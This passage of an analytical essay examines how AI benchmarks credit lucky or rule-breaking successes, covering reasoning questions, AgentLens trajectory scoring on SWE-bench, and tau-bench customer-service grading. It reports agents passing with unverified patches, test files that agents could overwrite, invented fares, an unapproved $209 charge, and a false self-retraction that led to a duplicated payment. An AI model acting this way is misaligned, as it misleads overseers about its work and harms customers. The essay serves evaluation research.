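The experts' labels also have limits. Only one expert labeled each solution, so the labels don't show how often two experts would have agreed, and the experts themselves described some cases as close calls. But they caught errors that the automatic judge missed, because they redid the work. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

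This weakness also affects the experiment with instructions. A model told to present a derivation may write something that looks more like one, and a judge that reads only the text may then flag it less often. Some of the fall in flagged solutions could come from a change in presentation.

### When a guess followed by a check is knowledge

If someone guesses that the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 3, and confirms this by substituting both numbers into the equation, they know the roots. A quadratic equation has at most two roots, so no other answer could pass this check. Such a check is *conclusive*, even if the guess was lucky. A check is *inconclusive* if other answers might pass it too.

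Substituting values into an equation can show that they are a solution, but not that they are the only one. Mang and colleagues asked several models how many pairs of positive real numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude 4 Sonnet found the pair a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and answered that there was only one. That answer is correct, but a few failed alternatives cannot rule out infinitely many others. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means can, because it shows that the left side is always at least 32ab, with equality only at that pair.

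A case from Ren and colleagues is harder to classify. A model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, calculated the percentage for that compound alone, and stopped. The 81% figure rules out the obvious alternatives, since thallium carbonate is 87% metal and thallium nitrate 77%, but the model never calculated those percentages. A chemist who already knew them could have stopped at the same point with good reason.

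By this standard, the six primes are a poor example of an answer without support. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so if the model really tested the six numbers for primality and multiplied them correctly, no other set of primes could be the answer. Ren and colleagues say that the search verified only that the candidate matched the product, but for a set of primes, that match is sufficient proof. Although the solution may well have avoided the ability that the question was testing, it left no doubt about the answer, so this is not a lucky correct answer in the sense used here.

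DAA combines these two complaints, that an answer lacks support and that a solution doesn't show a particular skill. The panel is asked whether search, guessing, recall or assertion replaced the expected derivation, so it can flag a search even when a conclusive check supports the answer. The 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers that the panel flagged therefore doesn't measure how many were lucky.

This matters for the most natural objection to the whole exercise. An engineer who needs the root of an equation does not care whether the model used algebra or bisection, and numerical search is a respectable skill in its own right. The results even give the objection some support. From the published rates for Claude Opus 4.7, flagged solutions had the right answer about 43% of the time and unflagged ones about 42%. (For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures are 26% and 47%, so this does not hold for every model,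 and the judges' mistakes blur the comparison.)

Ren and colleagues reply that hacking exists only where a question is meant to test a derivation. An early version of their judge flagged 75.5% of the solutions to plain knowledge questions, but this figure is meaningless because those questions are meant to test recall. They advise against using the audit on subjects that test recall and recommend auditing a mixed benchmark like HLE subject by subject.

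The reply works for anyone who reads a score as a measure of scientific reasoning. But it depends heavily on knowing which ability each question tests, and benchmarks usually store an answer with each question, not a description of that ability. The experts had to infer it from the question. The reply still leaves accuracy as the relevant score for the engineer, provided that the questions resemble the engineer's own and that someone can check the answers.

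A user who cannot check the answers needs a different figure, the share of answers that are right and properly supported by any method. Ren and colleagues do not report it, but their breakdown of strategies gives a rough idea of how many flagged solutions might count toward it. Numerical search, enumeration and extrapolation from patterns together made up 24.7% of the flagged solutions in mathematics and less than 7% in physics and chemistry. In all three subjects, more than two thirds of the flagged solutions involved a guessed formula or answer. Some of those guesses may have been conclusively checked, but most of the published examples resemble the thallium salt case, in which the model recalled one candidate and made no attempt to rule out the others.

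## Software repair: patches that pass the tests after a poor process

Software repair benchmarks grade an answer by running it. Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a bug report, the project's code from before the developers fixed the bug, and a sandbox where it can read files, run commands and make edits. The agent never sees the developers' fix or the tests used for grading. When the agent stops, the grader applies the agent's patch (the changes it made to the code) and runs those tests.

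The tests take the place of a reference answer. They allow more variation than a stored number, because the grader never compares the agent's patch with the developers' patch, and two repairs with no line in common can both pass. But the tests are incomplete, since they check the code only on the inputs that their author chose. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median leading agent's passing patches. Even perfect tests would evaluate only the patch, not how the agent produced it.

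Pass rates also no longer distinguish the best agents from one another. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified solve between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and Dong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of them.

### How AgentLens scores a trajectory

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) score both the patch and the trajectory that produced it. They call a patch a *Lucky Pass* if it passes the tests but its trajectory has a low process score.

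The AgentLens system first labels every action as one of four types. *Exploration* is reading and searching, *implementation* is editing the source code, *verification* is running tests or rereading an edited file, and *orchestration* is planning and bookkeeping. Fixed rules assign the labels without a language model. The labels depend on what the agent has already done, so opening a file usually counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards.

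To check the labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.933. The rules matched the consensus on 93.8% of those 192. The precision and recall figures reported by Sahoo and colleagues imply that the rules labelled about 63 actions as verification and that the annotators agreed with 54 of those labels, so AgentLens probably gives agents slightly too much credit for checking. Sahoo and colleagues instead describe the remaining errors as cautious ones, in which the rules label a check as exploration.

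AgentLens then builds a reference for each task by merging at least two passing trajectories, and normally five, into a branching diagram called a prefix tree acceptor. Suppose two agents search for the same function and open the same file, and then one edits that file while the other edits a different one. The diagram has two shared steps followed by two branches, and each path from start to finish is a known good route. Two actions can count as the same step if they touch the same function, if the lines they read or edit overlap by at least 30%, or if they are similar commands of the same kind. AgentLens never includes a run in the reference used to score it.

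The system then computes four signals:

- *Structural alignment* (weight 0.20) combines the share of a reference route that the run matched in order with the share of the run's own steps that match the reference.
- *Set coverage* (0.15) is the share of all reference steps that the run matched in any order.
- *Coherence* (0.30) rewards moving forward through the stages and penalises moving back. It is F/(F + B) × (1 − r/T), where F counts moves forward (such as exploration to implementation) or into orchestration, B counts moves back (such as verification to exploration), r counts blind retries, and T is the total number of moves.
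- *Temporal profile* (0.35) compares the mix of stages in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the reference. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 when two mixes are identical.

With each signal on a scale from 0 to 100, the process score is

0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × temporal profile.

The paper's appendix illustrates each signal with an orderly run and a chaotic one:

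| Signal | Orderly run | Chaotic run |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | 6 of 6 reference steps in order, 6 of its 8 own steps matched: 0.86 | 2 of 6 in order, 2 of 9 matched: 0.27 |
| Set coverage | 12 of 15 steps: 0.80 | 3 of 15 steps: 0.20 |
| Coherence | No moves back: 1.00 | Three regression cycles and a cluster of blind retries: 0.51 |
| Temporal profile | Divergences of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01: 0.98 | Tests early, explores late: 0.38 |

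Structural alignment is the harmonic mean of its two shares, which for the orderly run is 2 × 1.00 × 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.86. The appendix lists that run's temporal profile as 0.92, but the formula gives 1 − 0.06/3 = 0.98. The appendix doesn't combine the signals, but if each column described a single run, the orderly one would score about 93 (17.1 + 12 + 30 + 34.3) and the chaotic one about 37 (5.3 + 3 + 15.3 + 13.3).

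AgentLens rates a passing run Ideal if it scores 70 or above, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47. These tiers use a version of the score that includes the outcome, which gives every passing run ten points.

### One passing run in ten

Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 trajectories from eight models working in OpenHands, an open-source agent scaffold, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Only 47 tasks had the two passing trajectories needed for a reference. Those tasks had 1,815 trajectories, of which 1,136 passed. AgentLens rated 229 of the passing trajectories Ideal (20.2%), 785 Solid (69.1%) and 122 Lucky (10.7%).

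| Model | Lucky share of passing runs | Pass rate (rank) | Mean score of passing runs (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) |
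| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) |

GPT-4o changes rank the most, from last by pass rate to third by process score. The order of the eight models stays the same on the 22 tasks that all of them solved at least once, so GPT-4o's rise probably isn't explained by a weak model solving only easy tasks, where a tidy run is also easy. All eight are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the method is now of more interest than the rates.

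Three runs on the same task, a bug in the Requests library, all passed but received different scores for their process. GPT-4o, which scored 88, found the faulty call, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes. Opus 4.6, which scored 33, made a targeted edit and stopped after four steps without testing anything. GPT-4.1, which scored 22, spent 34 steps reading and searching with little visible progress.

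### Wasteful runs and lucky ones

AgentLens divides the Lucky Passes automatically into five mechanisms. The last column of this table matters most for deciding which of them deserve the name:

| Mechanism | Runs (share of Lucky Passes) | Typical pattern | Runs with no verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 (15.6%) | Fix within eight steps, then stop | 19 |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 (34.4%) | Retries and loops until something works | 17 |
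| Incomplete implementation | 41 (33.6%) | Little overlap with the reference repair | 18 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 (4.1%) | Long, unfocused reading | 1 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 (12.3%) | A sound route missing from the reference | 2 |

A repair process is *wasteful* if it uses more steps than the repair needed, and *lucky* if it leaves the agent without a good reason to think its patch is correct. A process can be either one without the other, and AgentLens mostly measures wastefulness.

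GPT-5.2-Codex's repair of the plotting library Matplotlib was clearly wasteful but not lucky. The agent began in the wrong directory and reread files. AgentLens counted 12 of its 18 steps as wasted and classified the run as brute force. But the agent also wrote a script that reproduced the bug, made a single edit, and then ran the script and several edge cases, so it had good evidence that the repair worked. GPT-4.1's one-line fix to the web framework Django was far more wasteful, but it was not lucky either. The agent corrected a failed edit, ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43, and then kept exploring for 57 more steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens in total.

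The coherence formula can even penalise self-correction. One agent might read the code, edit it, run a test that fails, read again, edit again and pass the test. It makes four moves forward and one back, so its coherence is 4/5, or 0.80. An agent that reads, edits and stops makes one move forward and none back, so its coherence is 1.00. The difference is worth six points in the final score. Other signals may offset this, because the references usually contain verification, and six points alone would rarely turn a good run into a Lucky one. Still, it is odd for a measure of process to give lower coherence to the agent that found and fixed its own mistake.

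Most kinds of waste are rarer in Lucky runs than in Ideal ones. Loops back to earlier work appear in 18.0% of Lucky runs and 47.6% of Ideal runs, and redundant steps appear in 24.6% and 57.2%. Sahoo and colleagues attribute similar differences between passing and failing runs to length, because thorough runs have more room for detours. Blind retries are also rarer in Lucky runs, but where they occur they waste more steps, 11.4 compared with 2.7 in an Ideal run.

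The 57 runs without verification, which make up 47% of the Lucky Passes and 5% of all passing runs, come closer to luck. The paper also reports missing verification in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but that figure must include runs that did only some of the checking, since 65 of the 122 contain at least one verification step. Even the 57 runs without any may not all be lucky. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, and a programmer who reads a function, sees an obvious slip and corrects it may have good reason to be confident before running anything. The sequence of stage labels can't show whether Opus 4.6 understood the code well enough to have such a reason.

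The count could also be too low. Rereading an edited file counts as verification, and so does running a script before the repair to confirm the bug exists, but neither tests the finished patch. The paper doesn't report how many Solid or Ideal runs lacked verification, so there may be more unchecked repairs outside the Lucky tier.

AgentLens infers incomplete implementation from low overlap with the reference, not from a fault in the patch. This mechanism sounds like the most serious one because its name suggests that the patch is wrong and the tests missed it, but low overlap doesn't establish that. In one published example that is especially hard to interpret, GPT-5.3-Codex passed the Requests task with a log that shows a script to reproduce the bug but no edit to the source code. GPT-4.1's passing run on the same task has no logged edit either. Tests that fail on the original code shouldn't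 pass unless something changed, so either AgentLens missed an edit or the tests passed for some other reason. Either way, the agent's process is the wrong place to look for the explanation. This task supplied 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, more than any other.

### References made from other passing runs

AgentLens has no independent standard of good repair work. Three of its four signals, with 70% of the weight, measure how closely a run resembles other runs that passed. On 30 of the 47 tasks, those runs included at least one Lucky Pass that could be merged into the reference. Removing the Lucky Passes raised the Lucky rate only from 8.3% to 9.2% and did not change the models' ranking.

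Sahoo and colleagues published a Lucky rate of 10.7%. The rate fell to 8.3% when they rebuilt the references from a fresh random choice of passing runs, excluding runs by the model being scored. With 1,136 passing runs, that is a drop from 122 Lucky Passes to about 94, even though the agents' actions were the same. The ranking of models is more stable than the label on a single run.

Scoring runs by their resemblance to a reference most obviously penalizes sound but unusual routes. GPT-5.2-Codex fixed a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx by reproducing the bug, confirming it, changing the order in which some filters ran, and testing the result. Its run scored 37 because it matched only 11.3% of the reference. However, AgentLens identified this run as divergent but valid, and excluding all 15 such runs lowers the Lucky rate only to 9.4%. The coherence signal also helps many unusual routes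 avoid low scores. About 53% of passing runs took an atypical but orderly path, and most of them probably landed in the Solid tier.

Another problem is that the cut-off does not establish that a run's process was unsound. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights on a pilot set of 278 trajectories to separate passing from failing runs as well as possible. The threshold that best divided the two groups was 46.4, which became the cut-off of 47. A Lucky Pass is therefore a passing run that scores more like the failing ones. This is a reasonable way to find suspicious runs, but the people in the agreement study labelled single actions, not whole trajectories, so their labels do not establish that the process was unsound either.

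The score also doesn't separate passing runs from failing ones very sharply. Its AUROC is 0.766, so a randomly chosen passing run outscores a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time. It classifies 72.0% of runs correctly, while predicting that every run passes would be right 62.6% of the time. Comparing a run with the most similar passing run does slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, but doesn't show where the run went wrong.

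The reported significance test is harder to accept. Sahoo and colleagues report p = 0.0017 for the evaluation set of 1,815 trajectories, but a separation this wide in so large a sample would give a much smaller value. Their introduction gives the same p-value for a pilot validation set, so it is unclear which sample was tested.

### What a low process score predicts

Other process scores also correlate with whether a run succeeds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, score coding trajectories without a reference. Their score rewards an agent for narrowing its search, doing what it just said it would do, and changing its approach after an error, and it deducts points for repeated commands and for runs with no real edit. The pass rate rises from 54.1% in the lowest-scoring tenth of runs to 86.9% in the highest. On general agent tasks, *ClawTrack* found a correlation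 of 0.466 between process score and success.

None of these studies tests whether a low-scoring pass makes failure more likely next time. A simple test would be to rerun an agent on tasks it passed once and compare its pass rate after Lucky runs with its rate after Ideal ones, controlling for task difficulty. The AgentLens data contain an average of nearly five trajectories per model and task, so they may already be enough for a first attempt.

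There is more evidence about training. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's passing runs, including every detour. Li and colleagues started from 155,144 passing trajectories by one model and picked three sets of 1,024: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring and a random choice. They trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

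| Training set | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest-scoring passing runs | 21.8% |
| Random passing runs | 24.8% |
| Highest-scoring passing runs | 27.6% |
| Passing runs chosen by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

Training on the worst passing runs made the model worse than it was before training. Run length doesn't explain the pattern, because choosing the shortest runs gave 24.2%, and choosing high-scoring runs with the same lengths as the random set gave 27.0%.

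The differences are small for a test of 500 tasks, though. With pass rates near 25%, the standard error of a difference between two independently tested models is about 2.7 points. The 2.8-point gap between the best and random sets could easily be chance. The 5.8-point gap between the best and worst sets is harder to attribute to chance, but Li and colleagues trained each model only once, so variation between training runs could explain part of it.

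Unlike AgentLens, this score was checked directly against human judgements. Software-engineering students compared pairs of passing runs on the same task without seeing the scores. On the 724 pairs where the verdict did not depend on which run came first, they agreed with the score 78.7% of the time. Both the students' judgements and the score mainly reflect how wasteful a run is. In the lowest-scoring training set, 64.3% of runs were flagged for faults such as loops, repeated errors or stopping early, compared with 1.0% in the highest-scoring set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not check whether a passing patch fixes the underlying cause. The experiment therefore suggests that imitating wasteful runs is harmful, but does not show whether imitating lucky ones is.

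*ClawTrack* reports larger gains on its general agent tasks. Its researchers trained models of three sizes on 5,000 correct trajectories, chosen either at random or by process score. For the largest model, choosing by process score raised the number of tasks passed in all three trials from 22 to 30, apparently out of 229. Some of that gain follows from the definition of a pass, which requires a good process score as well as a good outcome. The definition doesn't account for the rise in the outcome score from 0.551 to 0.637.

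*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Han trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding trajectories. The model was too weak to solve many tasks, so Han measured how well it predicted the actions in trajectories it had not seen. With 500 or 1,000 training examples, choosing high-quality passing runs improved on random selection by less than 1%, while doubling the number of examples cut the prediction error by almost 13%. At 2,000 examples the advantage of selection grew to 3.6%, but Han had chosen the test set with the same quality score as the training data. On randomly chosen test trajectories the two models had nearly equal errors (0.3943 and 0.3939), so the selected data may have taught the model the style of the high-quality runs more than it improved the model's coding skill.

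*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) rewrites the training runs instead of only selecting among them. Of the passing runs its two teacher models produced on training tasks, 7.6% and 9.3% used up all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally. The paper describes these as accidental passes, although an agent can also run out of steps after completing a sound repair, as GPT-4.1 nearly did on Django. The method uses the developers' patch to work out which facts an agent must discover before each edit makes sense, then assembles short trajectories in which the agent discovers them in order. A model trained on these trajectories solved up to 10.8 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than one trained on ordinary passing runs, and it still solved more when the amounts of training data were equal. The gain cannot be credited to the removal of lucky passes alone, because the new trajectories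 are also shorter and better grounded, and the full set covers tasks that the teacher had failed.

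## Customer service tasks: the right final record reached by breaking the rules

A customer service agent must reach the right result while following rules about what it may do and say. It can change a flight booking correctly but misquote the price or fail to ask for consent. *τ-bench*, the best-known benchmark for this kind of work, mainly grades the records the agent leaves behind.

### How τ-bench marks a conversation

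The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a policy document, with rules on matters such as who may cancel a flight, and tools for reading and changing a database of customers, orders and reservations.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know the saving each way. The reference answer is a database in which the agent has returned the bottle and done nothing else, plus two figures, 54.04 and 41.64, that must appear in the agent's messages. The reward is

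r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the messages contain the required text. Each factor is otherwise 0. The agent may look up any information and word its replies freely.

The tools enforce only some of the policy. For instance, they reject a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, but the agent must work out how many bags a passenger can check for free. The τ-bench paper acknowledges that a full reward may not guarantee success, because an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the same state as a confirmed return would.

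### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns an empty response to everything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with about 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, and the grader requires no particular text, so an empty response passes.

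The empty agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^k (the share of tasks passed in all of k runs) is also 38% for any k. A second agent, which outputs all the data it can reach, passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. It passed the extra tasks because their required text was a short string from the database.

These results show that a middling score can overstate how well an agent handles tasks that require it to do something. If an agent passes 60% of the airline tasks, including the 38% that the empty agent passes, it has passed only about 35% of the remaining tasks (22 of 62 percentage points).

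Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark should meet two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade shows the agent completed the task. The two can be hard to tell apart. The empty agent is their main example of failed task validity, but in their item-by-item assessment, τ-bench passes all ten task-validity checks and fails four outcome-validity checks. The empty agent seems to be better described as a failure of outcome validity, since a customer who gets no reply has not been served.

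They assessed ten benchmarks and found task-validity problems in seven and outcome-validity problems in seven. The faults push scores in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files, even inside a password-protected archive | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
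| WebArena (using websites) | Text matching ignores extra content, and an LLM judge accepts some wrong or empty answers | Overstated by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | The grader looks for page elements that live websites have since removed | Understated by 28 points for one agent on browser tasks |

In one WebArena task, the agent gave the length of a journey as 45 plus 8 minutes. The reference answer was 63 minutes, and the LLM judge marked the agent correct.

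One of the incomplete tests in SWE-bench Verified concerns seaborn, a Python plotting library that failed to handle missing values when fitting a curve. The test removes the same rows from both columns, so it accepted a patch that drops missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. That patch still fails whenever only one column has a gap. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents could pass about 5% of the tasks without a correct patch. Adding tests changed the leaderboard ranking of 24% of the agents, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by the same team.

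Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted τ-bench into Japanese in *J-tau* and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid, despite revisions to the benchmark since 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions.

The scoring software treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, and dropped those runs from the average if retries did not help. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, Qwen's score fell to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the scores of strong models.

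### Comparing what the agent saw, said and did

Repairing the grader in these ways would still leave the conversation itself largely unexamined. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation to examine it. They divide an agent's actions into reading (looking something up), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending the customer a message). They then compare these actions with the policy and with the results that the tools returned:

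| Check | What it compares | A failure from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The rules and the agent's actions | Cancelling a booking that did not qualify |
| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent said about them | Inventing a 48-hour free cancellation window |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did and its tool calls | Agreeing to a transfer and never making it |
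| Data faithfulness | The tool results and what the agent reported | Giving an 11 p.m. departure as 5 p.m. |

Each check scores 1 if the whole conversation is clean and 0 if there is any violation. Two more checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. The method multiplies all six by the benchmark's own success score:

gated success = success × compliance × policy faithfulness × execution × data faithfulness × intent × questions answered.

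A single zero makes the product zero, so one violation disqualifies the run. If a run passes the benchmark but fails the gate, Cao and colleagues call it a *corrupt success*.

### A customer who agreed to pay $69

One of their cases shows what checking only the final database can miss. A customer with Gold membership wants to upgrade a flight from basic economy to economy, change the passenger's name to his own, and add three bags. The agent, Mistral-Large-3, looks up his reservations and finds the right one.

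The agent then tells the customer that he paid $131, that the new fare is an estimated $200, and that the difference is $69. It has not looked up any economy fares. The customer agrees to pay $69 from his gift card. The agent makes the upgrade, and the tool charges $209. The agent then changes the name and adds the bags, which are free for Gold members.

τ-bench gives the run full marks. The cabin, passenger, bags and payment method all match the reference, and the task specifies no text that the messages must contain. The gate rejects it on three checks. The quoted fare did not come from any tool (data faithfulness), the customer had agreed to a much smaller charge (intent), and the policy requires confirmation before the agent takes the money (compliance).

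Two of the paper's claims look doubtful. Cao and colleagues say the agent invented the $131 to make the upgrade look cheap, because the tool showed a payment of $161. But the new fare was $340, and the $209 charged is exactly $340 − $131, so the booking system apparently used $131 as the old fare too. They also say the customer left believing he had paid $69 more, but the transcript shows the agent reporting a $209 upgrade afterwards. Even if both claims are wrong, the agent broke the rules, because it made up the new fare and charged three times what the customer had approved.

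### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customers. GPT-5 also judged the runs on the six checks, with access to the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript.

| Domain and model | Success rate, before → after gate | Share of successes corrupt | pass^4, before → after gate |
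|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| Retail, Kimi | 61% → 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% → 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% → 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% → 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% → 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

In retail, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi before the gate was applied and a lower one afterward. In the airline domain, the order of the three models did not change. The gate affects pass^4 especially strongly because a violation in any of the four runs disqualifies the task.

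A model can answer every question a customer asks and still give wrong information. Mistral answered every direct question in 99% of its airline conversations but reported data accurately throughout only 45% of them.

The corrupt share also depends on how strict the gate is. One Kimi conversation failed because the agent said that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and didn't mention that customers can upgrade the cabin. The gate counts this omission the same as an unapproved $209 charge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting violations by risk. Without such weights, the 27% to 78% range measures how often agents made any error the gate detected, and many of those errors may have been minor.

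### GPT-5 as judge of GPT-5

GPT-5 had the lowest corrupt share in both domains, but it was also the judge. Leniency towards its own style of answer could also explain this result.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them as corrupt, or 95%. The rate for each of the three agents was between 93.8% and 95.2%. This is good evidence that the judge rarely flagged successes wrongly. However, the review did not cover the successes that the judge had passed, so it cannot show whether the judge was too lenient and missed violations. It also did not cover the retail domain. A separate check of 150 randomly chosen assessments confirmed 89.3%, but the paper presents it as a check on reported errors, so it is little evidence about missed violations.

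In the published counts, GPT-5 succeeded in 120 of its 200 airline runs, and the judge flagged 32 of those. If the judge had missed 13 violations among the other 88, GPT-5's corrupt share would equal Kimi's. To equal Mistral's, the judge would have to have missed about 62. Favouritism alone could therefore explain the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5 and Mistral. Having people read a sample of the 88 would help show how many violations the judge missed.

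### Checks written into each task

A benchmark can avoid much of this dependence on a judge by stating in advance what each task requires. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) does this for 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including payments, travel and customer support. Each task has its own checks, which can cover the tool calls the agent must make, the details in those calls, their order, the content of the reply, the final records, and anything the agent must not do or change. Ordinary code applies all of these except the check on the reply, which a language model applies. A run succeeds only if it passes every check for its task.

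Sixteen systems achieved strict success rates between 64.3% and 83.6%. For the four systems analysed in detail, grading only the reply would have overstated strict success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points, or about 60 tasks. Most of the difference came from agents that gave an acceptable reply without making the required tool calls.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and do too much. In one task, a customer wanted to pay $15.50 through PayPal and should have earned 155 loyalty points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed the payment and correctly reported the points. When the simulated customer pressed it for timestamps and other details that the tools had not returned, it claimed that its earlier result had been made up, and later ran the entire checkout again. The customer ended up with 310 points and two transactions. The checks on the reply, the tool calls and their order all passed,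 and only the check on the final balance failed. The language model judging the reply also missed the agent's contradiction of its earlier report.

That task includes a check on the final records. Only 200 of the 555 tasks do, so a duplicated payment could pass in many of the others.

The benchmark also helps separate rule-breaking from incomplete work. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%. Nearly three quarters of the failures involved no prohibited act. The 91.2% can't be compared directly with the corrupt shares in Cao and colleagues' study, although it looks much better. It is a share of all runs rather than of successes, the models are mostly newer, and the checks cover only the prohibitions written down for each task. An agent that misstated a refund rule would usually not break any of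 them.

### Broken rules and accidental successes

Breaking a rule is a different fault from being right by luck. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the agent's conduct would still have produced the right record if an incidental detail had been different.

The 5 p.m. departure is mostly a case of misinformation, which could have left the customer waiting at the airport for six hours. Kimi's choice of flights was not lucky, because it found the right flights and changed the booking correctly. Luck played a larger part in the payment. Kimi first tried a certificate, which the tool rejected, and then switched to a gift card without asking. The gift card was the expected method, so the rejection helped produce the correct record.

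With the $69 upgrade, the agent broke the rules and reached the right final record partly by luck, because the simulated customer had no price limit. If he had been willing to pay $69 but not $209, the right outcome would have been no upgrade, and the agent would have bought it anyway.

Other successes were plainly accidental. A customer asked to move three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral quoted $1,197 for the whole group, but that was the price per passenger, and the true total was $3,591. The customer, played by a language model, told Mistral to go ahead but included the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so Mistral never got a turn to make the change. The reference record contained no change, so the run passed.

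On another task, two agents also passed by accident, though they behaved very differently. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation. Mistral offered to cancel it anyway, promised a $100 certificate that the policy did not allow, and described a replacement flight that it had never looked up. The customer accepted, and the conversation ended with the database unchanged, which earned Mistral full marks.

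GPT-5 refused the cancellation, found real flights and offered to book a new ticket, which the policy permits. The conversation again ended with the customer's confirmation. GPT-5 also passed, but if it had made the booking, it would have failed, because the grader accepts no change to the database at all. The task's written requirements say only that the agent must not cancel or change the original reservation, so they contradict the database check. The judge marked GPT-5 down for not making the promised booking, which it had no chance to make. (It had also tried to transfer the customer to a person after she had refused, so the run was not entirely clean.)

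Luck can also come from the agent's mistakes. A customer asked Kimi to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to New York. Kimi opened a reservation for a trip from Newark to Orlando, mistook it for the right one, and transferred the customer to a human agent with the wrong booking attached. The correct outcome was not to cancel, so the final database still matched the expected one.

Cao and colleagues do not report how many of the corrupt successes were accidental, so the 27% to 78% is not an estimate of lucky correct answers. The gate also misses some lucky matches. Yano and colleagues describe tasks in which the customer has several payment cards and the instructions do not say which to use. An agent could choose one, describe it accurately, get the customer's approval and match the reference by chance, without failing any of the six checks. The empty agent does nothing and makes no claims,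 so it would also pass the four consistency checks and could fail only the checks on the customer's wishes and questions.

Always giving the agent one more turn after the customer's last message would be a simple remedy for some of these accidents. Mistral could then have carried out its two improper promises, and the database check would have caught them. But GPT-5 could also have made its legitimate booking, and the grader would have failed that run too unless someone had first corrected the reference to allow new bookings.

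## Questions answered by searching: whether the evidence produced the answer

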